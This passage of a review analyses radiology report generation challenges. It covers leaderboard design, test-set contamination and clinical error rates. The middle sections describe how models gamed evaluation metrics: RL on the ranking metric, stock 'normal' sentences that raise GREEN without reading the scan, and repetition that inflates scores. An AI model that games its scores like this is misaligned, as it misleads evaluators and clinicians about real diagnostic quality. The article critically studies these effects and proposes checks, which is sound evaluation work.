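| CSMorgan | 5 |
| UMUTeam | 2 |
| JJ-VMed | 2 |
| sakthiii | 1 |

UMUTeam won with two runs, 0.007 ahead of DS4DH with 11. The generous limit on runs probably made little difference to first place. The test set had 19,267 images, so if captions' overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.001, and the best of 30 unrelated runs would gain only about 0.002 by chance. That could still have decided a closer contest, and with 250 test cases the gain would be about 0.02.

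For 2026, ImageCLEF cut the limit on test set submissions to three. Teams can also make up to ten submissions on the development set, with no more than five in one day. This division is better because teams can make their mistakes on data that don't decide the ranking.

### Public and hidden scores in RRG24

Xu and colleagues did not name the test set in their tables of RRG24 results. The winning team, Nicolson, Liu and colleagues (2024), reported separate scores for the public and hidden sets in *e-Health CSIRO at RRG24*. Their hidden scores match the official tables, so the official ranking uses the hidden set. Their paper also allows a comparison of the leading teams on both sets. The table gives the mean of the five metrics, calculated the same way as the official overall score.

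| Team | Findings, public | Findings, hidden | Impression, public | Impression, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tartan | 45.14 | – | – | – |
| MAIRA | 36.41 | 35.08 | 33.98 | 34.06 |
| e-Health CSIRO | 36.36 | 35.56 | 33.71 | 35.28 |
| AIRI | 34.36 | 33.55 | 31.12 | 32.98 |

In both sections, e-Health CSIRO was ahead of MAIRA on the hidden set but behind it on the public set. If the organisers had ranked by the public set, e-Health CSIRO would not have won either section.

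All three teams with scores on both sets did slightly worse on the hidden Findings, so those cases were probably harder. A drop shared by all the teams is not evidence for or against overfitting. The change in the gap between two teams is more informative. If the difference between two teams' scores on a case has a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed earlier, the 0.53-point change in the Findings gap is about one standard error, which chance easily explains. The 1.49-point change in the Impression gap is about three standard errors. The MAIRA team may have fitted some of its choices to the public set, whose reports every team could read. The two sets may also contain different mixtures of hospitals, which would favour different systems.

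The reversal also depends on the ranking rule. According to Nicolson and colleagues, F1-RadGraph determined the contest's leaderboard order, and e-Health CSIRO beat MAIRA on that metric on both test sets and in both sections. A team watching the leaderboard during the contest would have seen the two systems in the same order on both sets.

The tartan entry is harder to interpret because it led the public Findings by almost nine points on the mean, with a BLEU-4 of 21.59 against 12.26 for MAIRA, but is missing from the official tables. The public reference reports were open, so a system could have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. But tartan's F1-CheXbert was 59.70, almost the same as MAIRA's 59.71. A system that had memorised the reports should also have named the right diseases more often, so the lead may come from closer imitation of the hospitals' wording. Tartan may also be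 missing because Stanford AIMI did not count the scores of teams that provided neither a paper nor a thorough description of their system.

The hidden set was not entirely protected either, because a team could get more than one score from it. Nicolson and colleagues report hidden scores for three versions of their system, and Xu and colleagues counted 201 submissions from eight teams, about 25 each. The extra scores probably didn't affect which version Nicolson's team chose. On the Findings, the three versions scored 36.36, 35.22 and 32.55 on the public set and 35.56, 34.66 and 32.13 on the hidden set, so they ranked in the same order on both. The choice of version mattered because the second-best would have lost to MAIRA.

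### Same hospital, new hospital

RadSum23 allows a cleaner comparison, because Delbrouck and colleagues published four leaderboards, all ordered by F1-RadGraph. For reports on CT and MRI scans from intensive care patients in Boston, they divided one test set into a public half of 6,526 cases and a hidden half of 6,531. For chest X-rays, the public set of 1,624 cases came from the Boston hospital that supplied the training data, and the hidden set came from Stanford. Seven teams appear in both chest X-ray tables:

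| Team | Boston, public | Place | Stanford, hidden | Place among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utsa-nlp | 51.84 | 1 | 42.86 | 2 |
| ku-dmis-msra | 50.96 | 2 | 43.20 | 1 |
| shs-nlp | 49.00 | 3 | 38.40 | 4 |
| knowlab | 48.04 | 4 | 39.98 | 3 |
| e-health csiro | 44.95 | 5 | 23.86 | 6 |
| iuteam1 | 39.48 | 6 | 27.35 | 5 |
| nlpaueb | 36.92 | 7 | 23.26 | 7 |

Every team scored 8 to 21 points lower at the new hospital, but only three of the 21 pairs of teams changed order. On the CT and MRI reports, where the public and hidden halves came from the same hospital, three of 15 pairs changed order, excluding the team aimi. Scores on these reports were slightly higher on the hidden half, whereas overfitting to the public half would have made them lower.

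aimi itself came last on the public half, with 21.24, and third on the hidden half, with 35.12. Its BLEU-4 rose from 1.25 to 16.61 at the same time. No ordinary difference between two halves of one test set would do that, so the team probably uploaded a faulty file or an early version to the public leaderboard.

In RadSum23, a public test set from the same hospital gave a fair idea of how the systems would rank but a poor idea of the scores to expect elsewhere. The exception was e-health csiro, which lost almost half its score at Stanford, a drop that only an external test set could have exposed.

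Organisers don't always use the external set they announce. *Challenge for Vision-Language Modeling in 3D Medical Imaging (VLM3D)*, by Hamamci, Shit and colleagues, proposed scoring chest CT systems in the first edition, in 2025, on 2,000 closed internal cases and 1,024 closed cases from Boston University's hospital. Hamamci and colleagues state in their design for the 2026 edition that the Boston cases played no part in the 2025 ranking and that no radiologists evaluated the results. A high place in 2025 is therefore not evidence that a system works at a second hospital, although the original proposal gives that impression. The 2026 design requires external validation at Boston University and evaluation of the best systems by radiologists.

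### Test cases that systems have already seen

A hidden test set protects a ranking only if its cases did not appear in the systems' training data. Contamination occurs when test cases or their answers end up in that data. A system can then repeat what it has memorised, and its score no longer predicts how well it would perform on new patients.

The risk of test cases ending up in training data is clearest for MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray. ReXrank's public test sets use the released test portions of both collections, so researchers with access to the collections already have the reference reports. RRG24 participants had to prepare MIMIC-CXR themselves. Stanford AIMI gave them a script that assigned each case to the proper part of the data and called its use crucial. Only the script and the participants' good faith kept MIMIC-CXR's own test cases out of training.

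Contamination can also result from honest reuse of data. RRG24 placed 3,252 Findings sections from IU X-ray (under the name OpenI) in its training data and 85 in its validation data. The whole collection has only about 4,000 reports, and ReXrank uses 590 of its examinations as a test set. Unless the RRG24 organisers left those 590 out, many of them were in the training data of every system built for RRG24. One of these systems, CXRMate-RRG24, is on the ReXrank leaderboard. It did not come first on any of the eight metrics on IU X-ray, so any overlap gave it no obvious advantage. A few hundred reports among 344,394 may be too few for a model to memorise. Still, comparing this system on IU X-ray with one that never saw the collection may not be fair.

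A weaker form of the same problem can arise when the same patient appears in both the training and validation data. Samokhin and colleagues note that the RRG24 organisers split these data by examination but not by patient. Validation scores may therefore be somewhat too high, and a team that uses them to choose between versions of its system may pick the one that has best memorised individual patients. In REG 2025, Lee and colleagues split the data by patient.

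ImageCLEF takes its images and captions from open-access articles in PubMed Central, an online archive of medical research. The organisers withhold the test captions, but anyone can read them in the original articles. In 2026 teams received the test images 11 days before the deadline, long enough to search for an image online and find its caption.

A model may also have been trained on the articles before the contest began. In *Towards Clinically Faithful Medical Image Captioning via Enhanced Vision–Language Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a captioning system on ImageCLEF's 2025 data. One of its two image encoders, which turn images into numbers, is BioMedCLIP. That encoder had already been trained on 15 million image-caption pairs from PubMed Central to give an image and its caption similar numbers. If those pairs include a test image, the encoder's output for that image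 may carry traces of the hidden caption. The same could happen with any system that uses BioMedCLIP or a similar model, and large general-purpose language models have probably been trained on many of the same articles.

It is unclear whether this raises scores, but the organisers could test it with little effort. The 2025 data include articles published up to December 2024, and a model can't have memorised an article published after its training data were collected. If a system did clearly better on the older articles than on the newer ones, and systems without such pretraining did not, memorisation would be the likely cause.

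### What secrecy costs

Keeping images and reports private is the best protection against repeated submissions and contamination, but outsiders then have to take much of a ranking on trust. For example, *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which introduces a model for reading CT scans, lists published results for earlier chest CT systems, including COLIPRI-CRM. COLIPRI-CRM's developers report an F1 of 0.449 on a withheld test set but don't state the number of images. Outsiders can't work out the margin of error without that number, and they can't run a rival system on the same cases because the images are private.

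Public test sets can cause confusion too. Some of the systems in that comparison used 3,039 images from the validation data of CT-RATE, the public collection on which VLM3D is based, and another used 1,564 reports. The 3,039 images are separate reconstructions, meaning that several can be computed from the same scan with different settings. Two reconstructions of one scan are hardly independent, so 3,039 images give much less certainty than 3,039 patients would. Outsiders can spot and correct this problem only because the data are public.

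The most serious drawback of a hidden test set is that outsiders can't study the errors. An average of 0.475 on 1/FineRadScore doesn't show whether a system misses fractures or reports effusions that aren't there. To find out, a researcher needs the images and the generated and reference reports. Outsiders also can't check the reference reports, and a private set may contain as many faulty ones as Kontogeorgis and colleagues found among their hospital reports.

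Submitting software also has practical drawbacks. The organisers have to pay for the computing, which favours small models. The container usually has to run without an internet connection, which excludes models available only through a company's servers.

Organisers can release the hidden test data once a challenge has ended. Delbrouck and colleagues released the complete RadSum23 data with the participants' submissions, so a researcher with a new metric can apply it to the old entries. ImageCLEF published the complete evaluation files for 2026. A released test set can't serve as a hidden set again, so the organisers need new cases for the next edition.

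A standing leaderboard such as ReXrank has no such end date. Publishing the score of every private case would let outsiders calculate confidence intervals, but it would also give each team 10,000 numbers per submission instead of a few averages, enough to see which of two drafts was better for each patient. Releasing a small part of the set is safer. If Zhang and colleagues published 500 of the 10,000 examinations with their reports and ranked systems on the remaining 9,500, the standard errors would grow by less than 3%, and researchers could look for mistakes in the 500 released cases.

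## How a system can score higher without reporting better

A hidden test set keeps teams from seeing the answers, but they usually know the metrics in advance and can train their systems to score well on them. A metric that agrees with radiologists on ordinary reports may agree less well on reports from a system trained to score well on it.

### Training on the ranking metric

Developers usually train a report-writing system by imitation first. The system receives an X-ray and the beginning of the radiologist's report, predicts the next word, and adjusts its settings to make the radiologist's actual word more likely. The ranking metric plays no part in this. e-Health CSIRO, the winner of RRG24, added a second stage that used F1-RadGraph as a reward. The method, self-critical sequence training, is a form of reinforcement learning, and Nicolson and colleagues describe these steps for each training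 case:

1. The system writes a report by drawing each word at random from its 50 likeliest candidates.
2. It writes a second, default report by taking the likeliest word every time.
3. A script compares both reports with the radiologist's and computes F1-RadGraph for each.
4. If the sampled report beats the default one, the training update raises its probability. If it does worse, the update lowers its probability.

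Training tries to reduce the quantity

loss = −(score of sampled report − score of default report) × log(probability of sampled report)

Suppose the default report scores 0.30. Training makes a sampled report that scores 0.35 more likely and one that scores 0.20 less likely. The second update has twice the weight because 0.20 is twice as far from 0.30 as 0.35 is. The metric gives one number for the whole report, so the update affects every word in it. If a report scores well because it names an effusion, its phrasing about the heart becomes more likely too.

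The team also added an entropy term, which encourages the system to spread its probability over many words, so that it doesn't settle on a few common phrases. (The paper's formula adds this term to the loss, which would have the opposite effect, so the sign is probably a misprint.) The scores for the Findings section on the hidden test set were:

| Training | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | F1-CheXbert | F1-RadGraph | Mean |
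|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.12 | 25.43 | 51.10 | 50.02 | 22.99 | 32.13 |
| Plus self-critical training | 10.25 | 26.10 | 53.88 | 55.78 | 27.29 | 34.66 |
| Plus the entropy term | 11.68 | 26.16 | 53.80 | 57.49 | 28.67 | 35.56 |

If it had trained by imitation alone, the team would have come third, behind MAIRA and AIRI. F1-CheXbert and F1-RadGraph account for 77% of the total improvement. The team had used F1-RadGraph as the training reward and F1-CheXbert on the validation data to choose which saved version to keep. BLEU-4 fell under plain self-critical training and recovered only when the team added the entropy term. On the Impression section, all five metrics rose under self-critical training, with or without the entropy term.

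The same group had already done this in an earlier contest. In *A Concise Model for Medical Image Captioning*, Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman (2023) describe training on BERTScore, which was then the primary metric of ImageCLEF's caption contest. They won with a score of 0.643.

### Training on substitutes

A team can also train on metrics that merely resemble the official ones. Kim, Shin and Lim (2026), in *Clinically Structured Surrogate Rewards for Post-SFT Medical Image Captioning*, did this for ImageCLEF's 2026 caption task. Their system writes several captions for each image and favours those with the best weighted sum of four rewards:

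| Reward | Weight | Closest official metric |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 from a biomedical language model | 40% | BERTScore recall |
| Shared words and nearby word pairs | 40% | ROUGE-1 |
| Whether the generated and reference captions resemble the same training images | 10% | Image-caption similarity, which uses the same image model |
| Matching findings, negations and relations | 10% | UMLS concept F1, loosely |

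The organisers scored three models before and after this training, on two versions of the task. The overall score rose in all six comparisons, by 3.4% on average. On the standard version, MedGemma went from 0.367 to 0.380 and Qwen3-VL from 0.369 to 0.381. The contest's winner scored 0.376, so the training moved both models from below the winning score to above it.

About a third of MedGemma's gain came from the two factuality metrics. The rest came from the four relevance metrics, with ROUGE-1 contributing the most. This is consistent with the reward, which gives 80% of its weight to similarity to the reference text. Kim and colleagues state that their analyses don't independently verify that the captions are clinically correct.

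### Style, choice and length

A system can raise its score without reporting any new findings, most simply by copying the style of the hospital that supplied the references. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that reached an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046 after a first phase of training with a clinical F1 score as its only reward. A second phase with BLEU-2 as a reward raised BLEU-4 to 0.097, while F1 barely changed, at 0.516. In a contest scored like RRG24, that 5.1-point gain in BLEU-4 would add about one point to the five-metric mean, twice the margin by which e-Health CSIRO won on Findings.

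The format of the training reports also affects scores. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite CT reports from several sites into one fixed order and delete statements that a finding was absent. On the CT-RATE collection, a model trained on the rewritten reports scored 20.2% higher on RaTEScore than one trained on the originals. The gains were smaller on collections with fewer stock negative statements. Scores also rose on scans from hospitals outside the training data, which suggests that the model learned something about disease as well as format from the cleaner text.

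Teams can also generate several reports and submit one. MAIRA did so in RRG24 for patients with more than one image, and according to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 picked the best. To raise its score, a team can instead compare its drafts using the ranking metric and submit the one most similar to the others, which stand in for the unknown reference. This favours the most common wording and findings. If three of ten drafts mention a small nodule, the chosen draft will probably be one of the seven that don't.

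A system can also raise its score by changing the length of its reports, and whether longer or shorter reports score higher depends on the metric. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained one chest X-ray model with four different rewards. One of these was GLEU, a relative of BLEU designed for single sentences.

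| Reward | BERTScore | F1-CheXbert (micro) | F1-RadGraph | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| F1-RadGraph | 48.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

With F1-RadGraph as the reward, reports shrank to less than half their length and every other metric got worse. Even F1-RadGraph improved less than it did under the other three rewards. e-Health CSIRO's result with the same metric looks very different, which may be partly because Gundersen and colleagues rewarded a stricter version of it. e-Health CSIRO also kept the version of its model with the best F1-CheXbert, which would have ruled out a model that stopped naming diseases.

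Training a model to score well on GREEN can instead make its reports longer. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the model CheXagent write four reports for each training X-ray, used GREEN to find the best and the worst, and trained the model to prefer the best. When they also chose the training settings by GREEN, the average report grew from 56 to 140 words, although the radiologists' reports averaged 58. Most of the extra text was repetition.

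Repetition probably works by raising GREEN's count of matched findings. A report with two matches and two errors scores 0.50. If the judge counts each match twice because the report states it twice, the score becomes 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Hein and colleagues corrected for this with

length-controlled GREEN = GREEN ÷ max(1, words in the generated report ÷ words in the reference)

Choosing the settings by this score reduced the average length to 69 words. The correction also penalises a report that is longer than its reference only because it is more thorough.

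A system that writes longer reports is not always gaming the score. Reports from CheXagent-2, a newer model, averaged 47 words before the same training and 61 after it, which brought them closer to the length of the radiologists' reports.

Developers can also build safeguards into the reward. *NV-Reason-CT* describes a reward that subtracts points for answers shorter than 180 or longer than 900 tokens (words or parts of words) and gives no credit for findings when an answer lists an abnormality together with "no finding". But this reward checks the findings in a list at the end of the report, so a model could earn it with a correct list and wrong prose. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since the written reports reached an F1 of 0.592, close to the 0.614 for direct yes-or-no answers.

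### Why writing "normal" pays

The clearest example of a gain without new findings comes from AMOS-MM, a 2024 MICCAI challenge on CT scan reports, which used GREEN as its official metric. *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation*, by Baharoon, Ma and colleagues, describes the system that came second. After the main model wrote its report, the system extended the text in two steps. First, another model answered yes-or-no questions about common findings in the scan, and a program added the answers to the report. Then the program searched the report for a list of organs and conditions and added a stock normal statement for each one missing. For example, a chest report that didn't contain the word "heart" gained two sentences saying that the heart was normal.

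| Report | GREEN, chest | GREEN, abdomen | GREEN, pelvis | GREEN, average | RaTEScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.243 | 0.358 | 0.499 | 0.366 | 0.573 | 0.272 |
| With yes-or-no answers | 0.260 | 0.391 | 0.526 | 0.392 | 0.599 | 0.264 |
| With stock normal sentences as well | 0.287 | 0.415 | 0.708 | 0.470 | 0.601 | 0.207 |

The two steps raised GREEN by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Three quarters of the gain came from the stock sentences, which the program added without using the scan. Pelvis reports gained most, probably because they contain more normal findings. RaTEScore, which gives abnormal findings more weight, hardly changed.

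Stock sentences make a report more complete, and a doctor may want to read that the bladder is normal. But if the model has missed a bladder tumour, that sentence is false. GREEN would already have counted the missing tumour as an error, so adding the false reassurance may lower the score only slightly further or not at all.

Writing "normal" pays because most possible findings are absent from most scans. Suppose that a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 100 are positive:

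| Report | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correctly normal | Accuracy | F1 | CRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| A system that reads the scan | 60 | 40 | 80 | 820 | 88% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Everything abnormal | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The blank report has higher accuracy than a system that finds 60 of the 100 abnormalities. The same happens with real systems. In the chest CT test set that Hamamci and colleagues used, calling everything normal would have been right for 80.7% of the labels. The four systems they compared were right for 78.5% to 80.3%, according to their published counts.

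CRG removes this reward by giving no credit for correct normal labels. In the example, finding or missing an abnormality counts for 4.5 points, and a false alarm counts for 1.

This creates a different incentive if developers train on CRG, as its designers suggest. Let p be the probability that a finding is present and w the weight for finding or missing one. Reporting the finding earns p × w − (1 − p) on average, and leaving it out earns −p × w. Reporting is therefore better whenever

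p > 1 ÷ (1 + 2w)

With CRG's weights, the right-hand side equals the share of positive labels in the test set. A system trained on CRG would therefore learn to report any finding more than 10% likely in the example, or more than 19% likely in the chest CT data. About four in five findings just above the CT threshold would be false alarms. This may suit a hospital whose main concern is missed disease, but radiologists would have to delete a lot of text.

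### When the reward improves the report

Training by imitation treats a wrong word about a tumour much like a wrong word about the heart's outline. A reward based on clinical content can correct this. In the experiment by Gundersen and colleagues, the RadCliQ reward raised the GREEN score from 29.1 to 32.7, although GREEN was not part of the reward. The reports also became shorter, so padding can't explain the gain. Liu and colleagues report that UniRG-CXR, trained on several ReXrank metrics at once, also improved on RaTEScore, which they had left out of the reward.

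The count of clinical errors is weaker evidence. CheXprompt, a language-model metric, found at most one error in 21.3% of UniRG-CXR's reports and 16.1% of MedVersa's. But CheXprompt was part of UniRG-CXR's reward, so the system had been trained to score well on it.

Radiologists could settle the matter by comparing reports from the same model before and after such training. The existing studies come only partly close:

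- Liu and colleagues had four radiologists rate reports from UniRG-CXR, GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa against the X-rays. UniRG-CXR got the best ratings and had the fewest errors. The four models differ in much more than their rewards, though, so the result can't show what the reward contributed.
- *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes six physicians who compared a reward-trained system's reports with the hospital's own for 10 X-rays, without knowing which was which. Their votes were nearly even, with a slight preference for the system. The paper takes this as a sign that the system did more than overfit the metrics, but the physicians never saw reports from the model before this training.
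- Hein and colleagues did make a before-and-after comparison, with one radiologist and three cases. In one case, CheXagent-2 had wrongly called the lungs clear and missed fluid on both sides, and the trained version corrected both errors. The other two cases gave a similar result, but some of the trained models' reports repeated themselves.

Three cases can illustrate an improvement but are too few to measure it. If radiologists truly preferred the trained version 60% of the time, a study would need about 200 pairs of reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% threshold.

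### Checks organisers can run

Organisers can put trivial entries on the leaderboard, such as a constant report that calls everything normal. A template like this nearly matched the best system on IU X-ray. A contest that supplies earlier examinations also needs an entry that copies the patient's previous report. When Liu and colleagues tested this baseline on MIMIC-CXR, MedGemma, GPT-4o and GPT-5 barely beat it, so these systems may be repeating old findings rather than reading the new image.

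A shuffled baseline estimates how much of any system's score depends on the patient. Organisers score each generated report against another patient's reference and compare the average with the real score. If a system gets 0.50 with the right references and 0.42 with the wrong ones, only 0.08 depends on the patient, and the rest comes from style and common findings. Some of that 0.08 may not come from the images, because some systems also receive the reason for the examination and can guess likely findings from it. Organisers who run the software themselves can swap only the images to see how much the system relies on them.

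Challenge organizers can edit every entry in ways known to raise scores, such as adding stock sentences about normal findings or repeating each sentence, and then score the reports again. If the ranking changes, the metric is rewarding something other than reading the scan.

Finally, organisers can withhold a metric until the contest ends. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is useful. The researchers trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray, and a separate checking model used the checklist to judge sentences from a report. Entering every unmentioned finding as absent, as in the training format, made the measured improvement larger with the checker used in training and smaller with an independent one. The planned comparison estimated the effect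 at 6.2% (95% interval 2.0% to 10.5%). The reference answers came from written reports rather than radiologists' review, so they contain some errors.

The withheld metric must have different weaknesses from the published one. RaTEScore would have exposed the stock sentences in AMOS-MM, while a second metric that counts matched normal findings would have rewarded them again. RRG24's organisers ran GREEN after the contest, but only on the top two teams, so the results couldn't show whether a lower-ranked team deserved a better place. Teams may object to being ranked by a rule they never saw, so organisers can keep the published metric for the ranking and release the withheld scores beside it.

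## What a high rank shows about clinical readiness

A system can earn a high rank fairly and still not be ready for use in a hospital. A leaderboard gives an average score over many patients, but a clinic considering the system needs to know which errors remain, how serious they are, which patients they affect, and what happens when a radiologist starts from the system's draft report. Organisers can answer part of this by publishing more than averages, but only studies with radiologists can show how the draft affects the final report.

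### Errors on normal and abnormal X-rays

The ReXrank challenge published more detail than most challenges do. For the 10,000 private examinations, Zhang and colleagues counted how many of each system's reports had no significant error and how many had no actionable error, separately for normal and abnormal X-rays. The table gives the share with no significant error.

| System | Abnormal X-rays | Normal X-rays |
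|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 43.3% | 89.0% |
| MAIRA-2 | 42.0% | 92.0% |
| MoERad-IU | 38.1% | 90.2% |

Actionable errors were much more common. On abnormal X-rays, only 11.7% of MedVersa's reports and 10.8% of MAIRA-2's were free of them. CXRMate-ED did slightly better, at 13.0%, although it ranked fourth in the challenge. Most systems avoided actionable errors in 5% to 15% of reports on abnormal X-rays and 60% to 75% of reports on normal ones.

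The paper doesn't define actionable or significant errors, but the numbers fit FineRadScore's four grades of severity if an actionable error is anything above grade 1 and a significant error is grade 3 or 4. On that reading, 11.7% of MedVersa's reports on abnormal X-rays were grade 1, 31.6% grade 2 and 56.7% grade 3 or 4. If the last group were all grade 3, the average would be 2.45. MedVersa's published score for abnormal X-rays, 0.396, corresponds to an average of about 2.53, so roughly 7% or 8% of the reports would have contained a grade 4, or emergency-level, error.

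The paper also calls the reports without significant errors "error-free", which is too generous because about three quarters of those MedVersa reports still contained an actionable error.

MAIRA-2's results in a clinic would depend heavily on how many of the X-rays were abnormal. Judging from its scores on normal, abnormal and all X-rays, about 62% of the test set was abnormal. About 61% of the system's reports on that set had no significant error. In a clinic where only 20% of X-rays were abnormal, that figure would rise to about 82%, but the reports for patients with abnormal X-rays, who most need an accurate one, would be no better.

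### The same system at different hospitals

Zhang and colleagues ranked the systems separately at 30 hospital sites, and MedVersa's place ranged from first to 20th. MAIRA-2 was steadier, coming first at eight sites and rarely falling below sixth, while CXRMate came first at three sites and 21st at another. Zhang and colleagues describe Libra inconsistently, as one of the two steadiest systems in the results section and as less consistent in the discussion.

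A system that falls from first place to 20th may produce only slightly worse reports, because the top 20 systems in the overall ranking differ by only about 0.13 of a severity grade. If a site supplied 200 examinations and the difference between two systems' ratings had a standard deviation of one grade across patients, the standard error of the gap between the systems would be 0.07. Chance could therefore move a system several places at one site, on top of any real differences between hospitals.

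A system's error rate on a hospital's own patients is more useful to that hospital than the system's rank. A hospital that supplied no data to the contest has to measure that rate itself.

### Newer systems, judged by radiologists

The ReXrank challenge closed in March 2025, so its error rates come from models that are now at least 20 months old. UniRG-CXR has since scored much higher, but most of its reports still contained more than one clinical error.

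The best recent comparison with radiologists is *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Five models each wrote a report from a single frontal X-ray for each of 478 patients who had come to a Korean emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms. Three chest radiologists then rated these reports and the hospital's original ones, in random order and without knowing the source.

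The table gives three of the results. A serious miss was a clinically significant error that the rater considered unacceptable. This is the worst grade on a scale that American radiologists use to review each other's work. Usable reports needed at most minor edits. Hallucinations were statements that nobody could have derived from the single image, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray.

| Source of the report | Serious miss | Usable | Hallucination |
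|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead, a commercial model from Soombit.ai, did better than the hospital's own radiologists. MedVersa and MAIRA-2, which shared the best score in the ReXrank challenge, did clearly worse. MedGemma, a more general medical model from Google, came closer to the radiologists than either.

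AIRead's lead may well be smaller elsewhere. Soombit.ai is among the affiliations on the paper. Residents wrote about three quarters of the hospital reports, and specialists wrote the rest while covering for striking junior doctors. On the other hand, some of the hospital's radiologists may have seen the patient's CT scan before they finished the report, which would have helped them. MAIRA-2 can use earlier X-rays and reports but received none, which may partly explain its many hallucinations.

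Each patient also had a chest CT on the same day, so Lim and colleagues could check which of the CT findings each report mentioned. The table shows how many patients had a report that mentioned a finding visible on CT. The last column shows how many had a report that mentioned a lung opacity (a hazy or dense patch) when the CT showed none.

| Source of the report | Lung opacity (of 257) | Pleural effusion (of 202) | Nodule or mass (of 112) | Pneumothorax (of 9) | False lung opacity (of 221) |
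|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 156 | 87 | 23 | 7 | 33 |
| AIRead | 200 | 138 | 41 | 7 | 65 |
| MedGemma | 197 | 145 | 30 | 2 | 116 |
| MAIRA-2 | 132 | 88 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| MedVersa | 101 | 97 | 4 | 4 | 29 |
| Lingshu | 42 | 43 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

These counts would be much more useful to a clinic than a rank. MedVersa mentioned a nodule or mass in only 4 of the 112 patients who had one, which would rule it out for a lung clinic. MedGemma found many opacities but also reported them in more than half of the patients without any. CT shows many things that an X-ray can't, so not every missed finding is a mistake, but this limit applies equally to every system.

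General-purpose models have done worse in such tests, though the published results are ageing. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Janus-Pro-CXR, an open general model adapted to chest X-rays. On 300 X-rays from Chinese hospitals, experts gave its reports an average quality score of 3.22, compared with 1.70 for ChatGPT 4o and 1.57 for the unadapted model. ChatGPT 4o dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about the general models available in late 2026.

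### How often radiologists make mistakes

Error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often radiologists make errors. For Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, a panel of radiologists compared reports by a model called Flamingo-CXR with the original hospital reports. They looked for clinically significant errors in both. For X-rays of hospital inpatients and outpatients, the results were:

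| Which report had a clinically significant error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 24.8% |
| Only the model's | 22.8% |
| Only the radiologist's | 14.0% |
| Neither | 38.4% |

The model's reports had a significant error in 47.6% of cases and the radiologists' in 38.8%. At least half of the panel rated the model's report as good as the original or better in 77.7% of these cases, and in 56.1% of intensive care cases. For X-rays with no relevant abnormality, the figure was 94%, so the gap between normal and abnormal patients appears here too.

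An earlier version of the study, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), found that the model's errors most often concerned a finding or its location, while the radiologists' errors most often concerned a finding or its severity. Because their weaknesses differ, a radiologist and a model can correct each other when drafting reports.

The earlier version also tested this by having radiologists edit the model's drafts. Other radiologists compared the edited reports with reports written by radiologists alone. At least one of two raters judged the edited report at least as good in 80% of inpatient cases and 66% of intensive care cases. This standard is lenient because only one rater had to reach that verdict. If the raters judged independently, each would have reached it in only about 55% of inpatient cases and 42% of intensive care cases.

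A larger chest X-ray study, described in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, had a similar result. Readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports, out of 8,580 ratings of each. They noted missed findings in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. The ratings include repeated judgements of the same cases, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

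### What happens when a radiologist uses the draft

Most hospitals using these systems would have a radiologist check every report. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies test algorithms alone rather than with radiologists in their normal work. Several studies do test algorithms and radiologists together, in settings ranging from laboratory exercises to routine care.

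Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, ran a small pilot with 20 chest CT scans and three readers. Each reader edited either a simulated draft report or the standard template for a normal scan. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original hospital reports and added one to three errors in half of the cases.

In a 2025 *Radiology* study, Hong and colleagues had five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that the drafts saved 14 seconds per image and raised the radiologists' sensitivity for some findings.

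Bai and colleagues tested Janus-Pro-CXR on 296 new patients at three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one junior radiologist started from the AI draft and another wrote a report without it. A senior radiologist then reviewed both and issued the final report.

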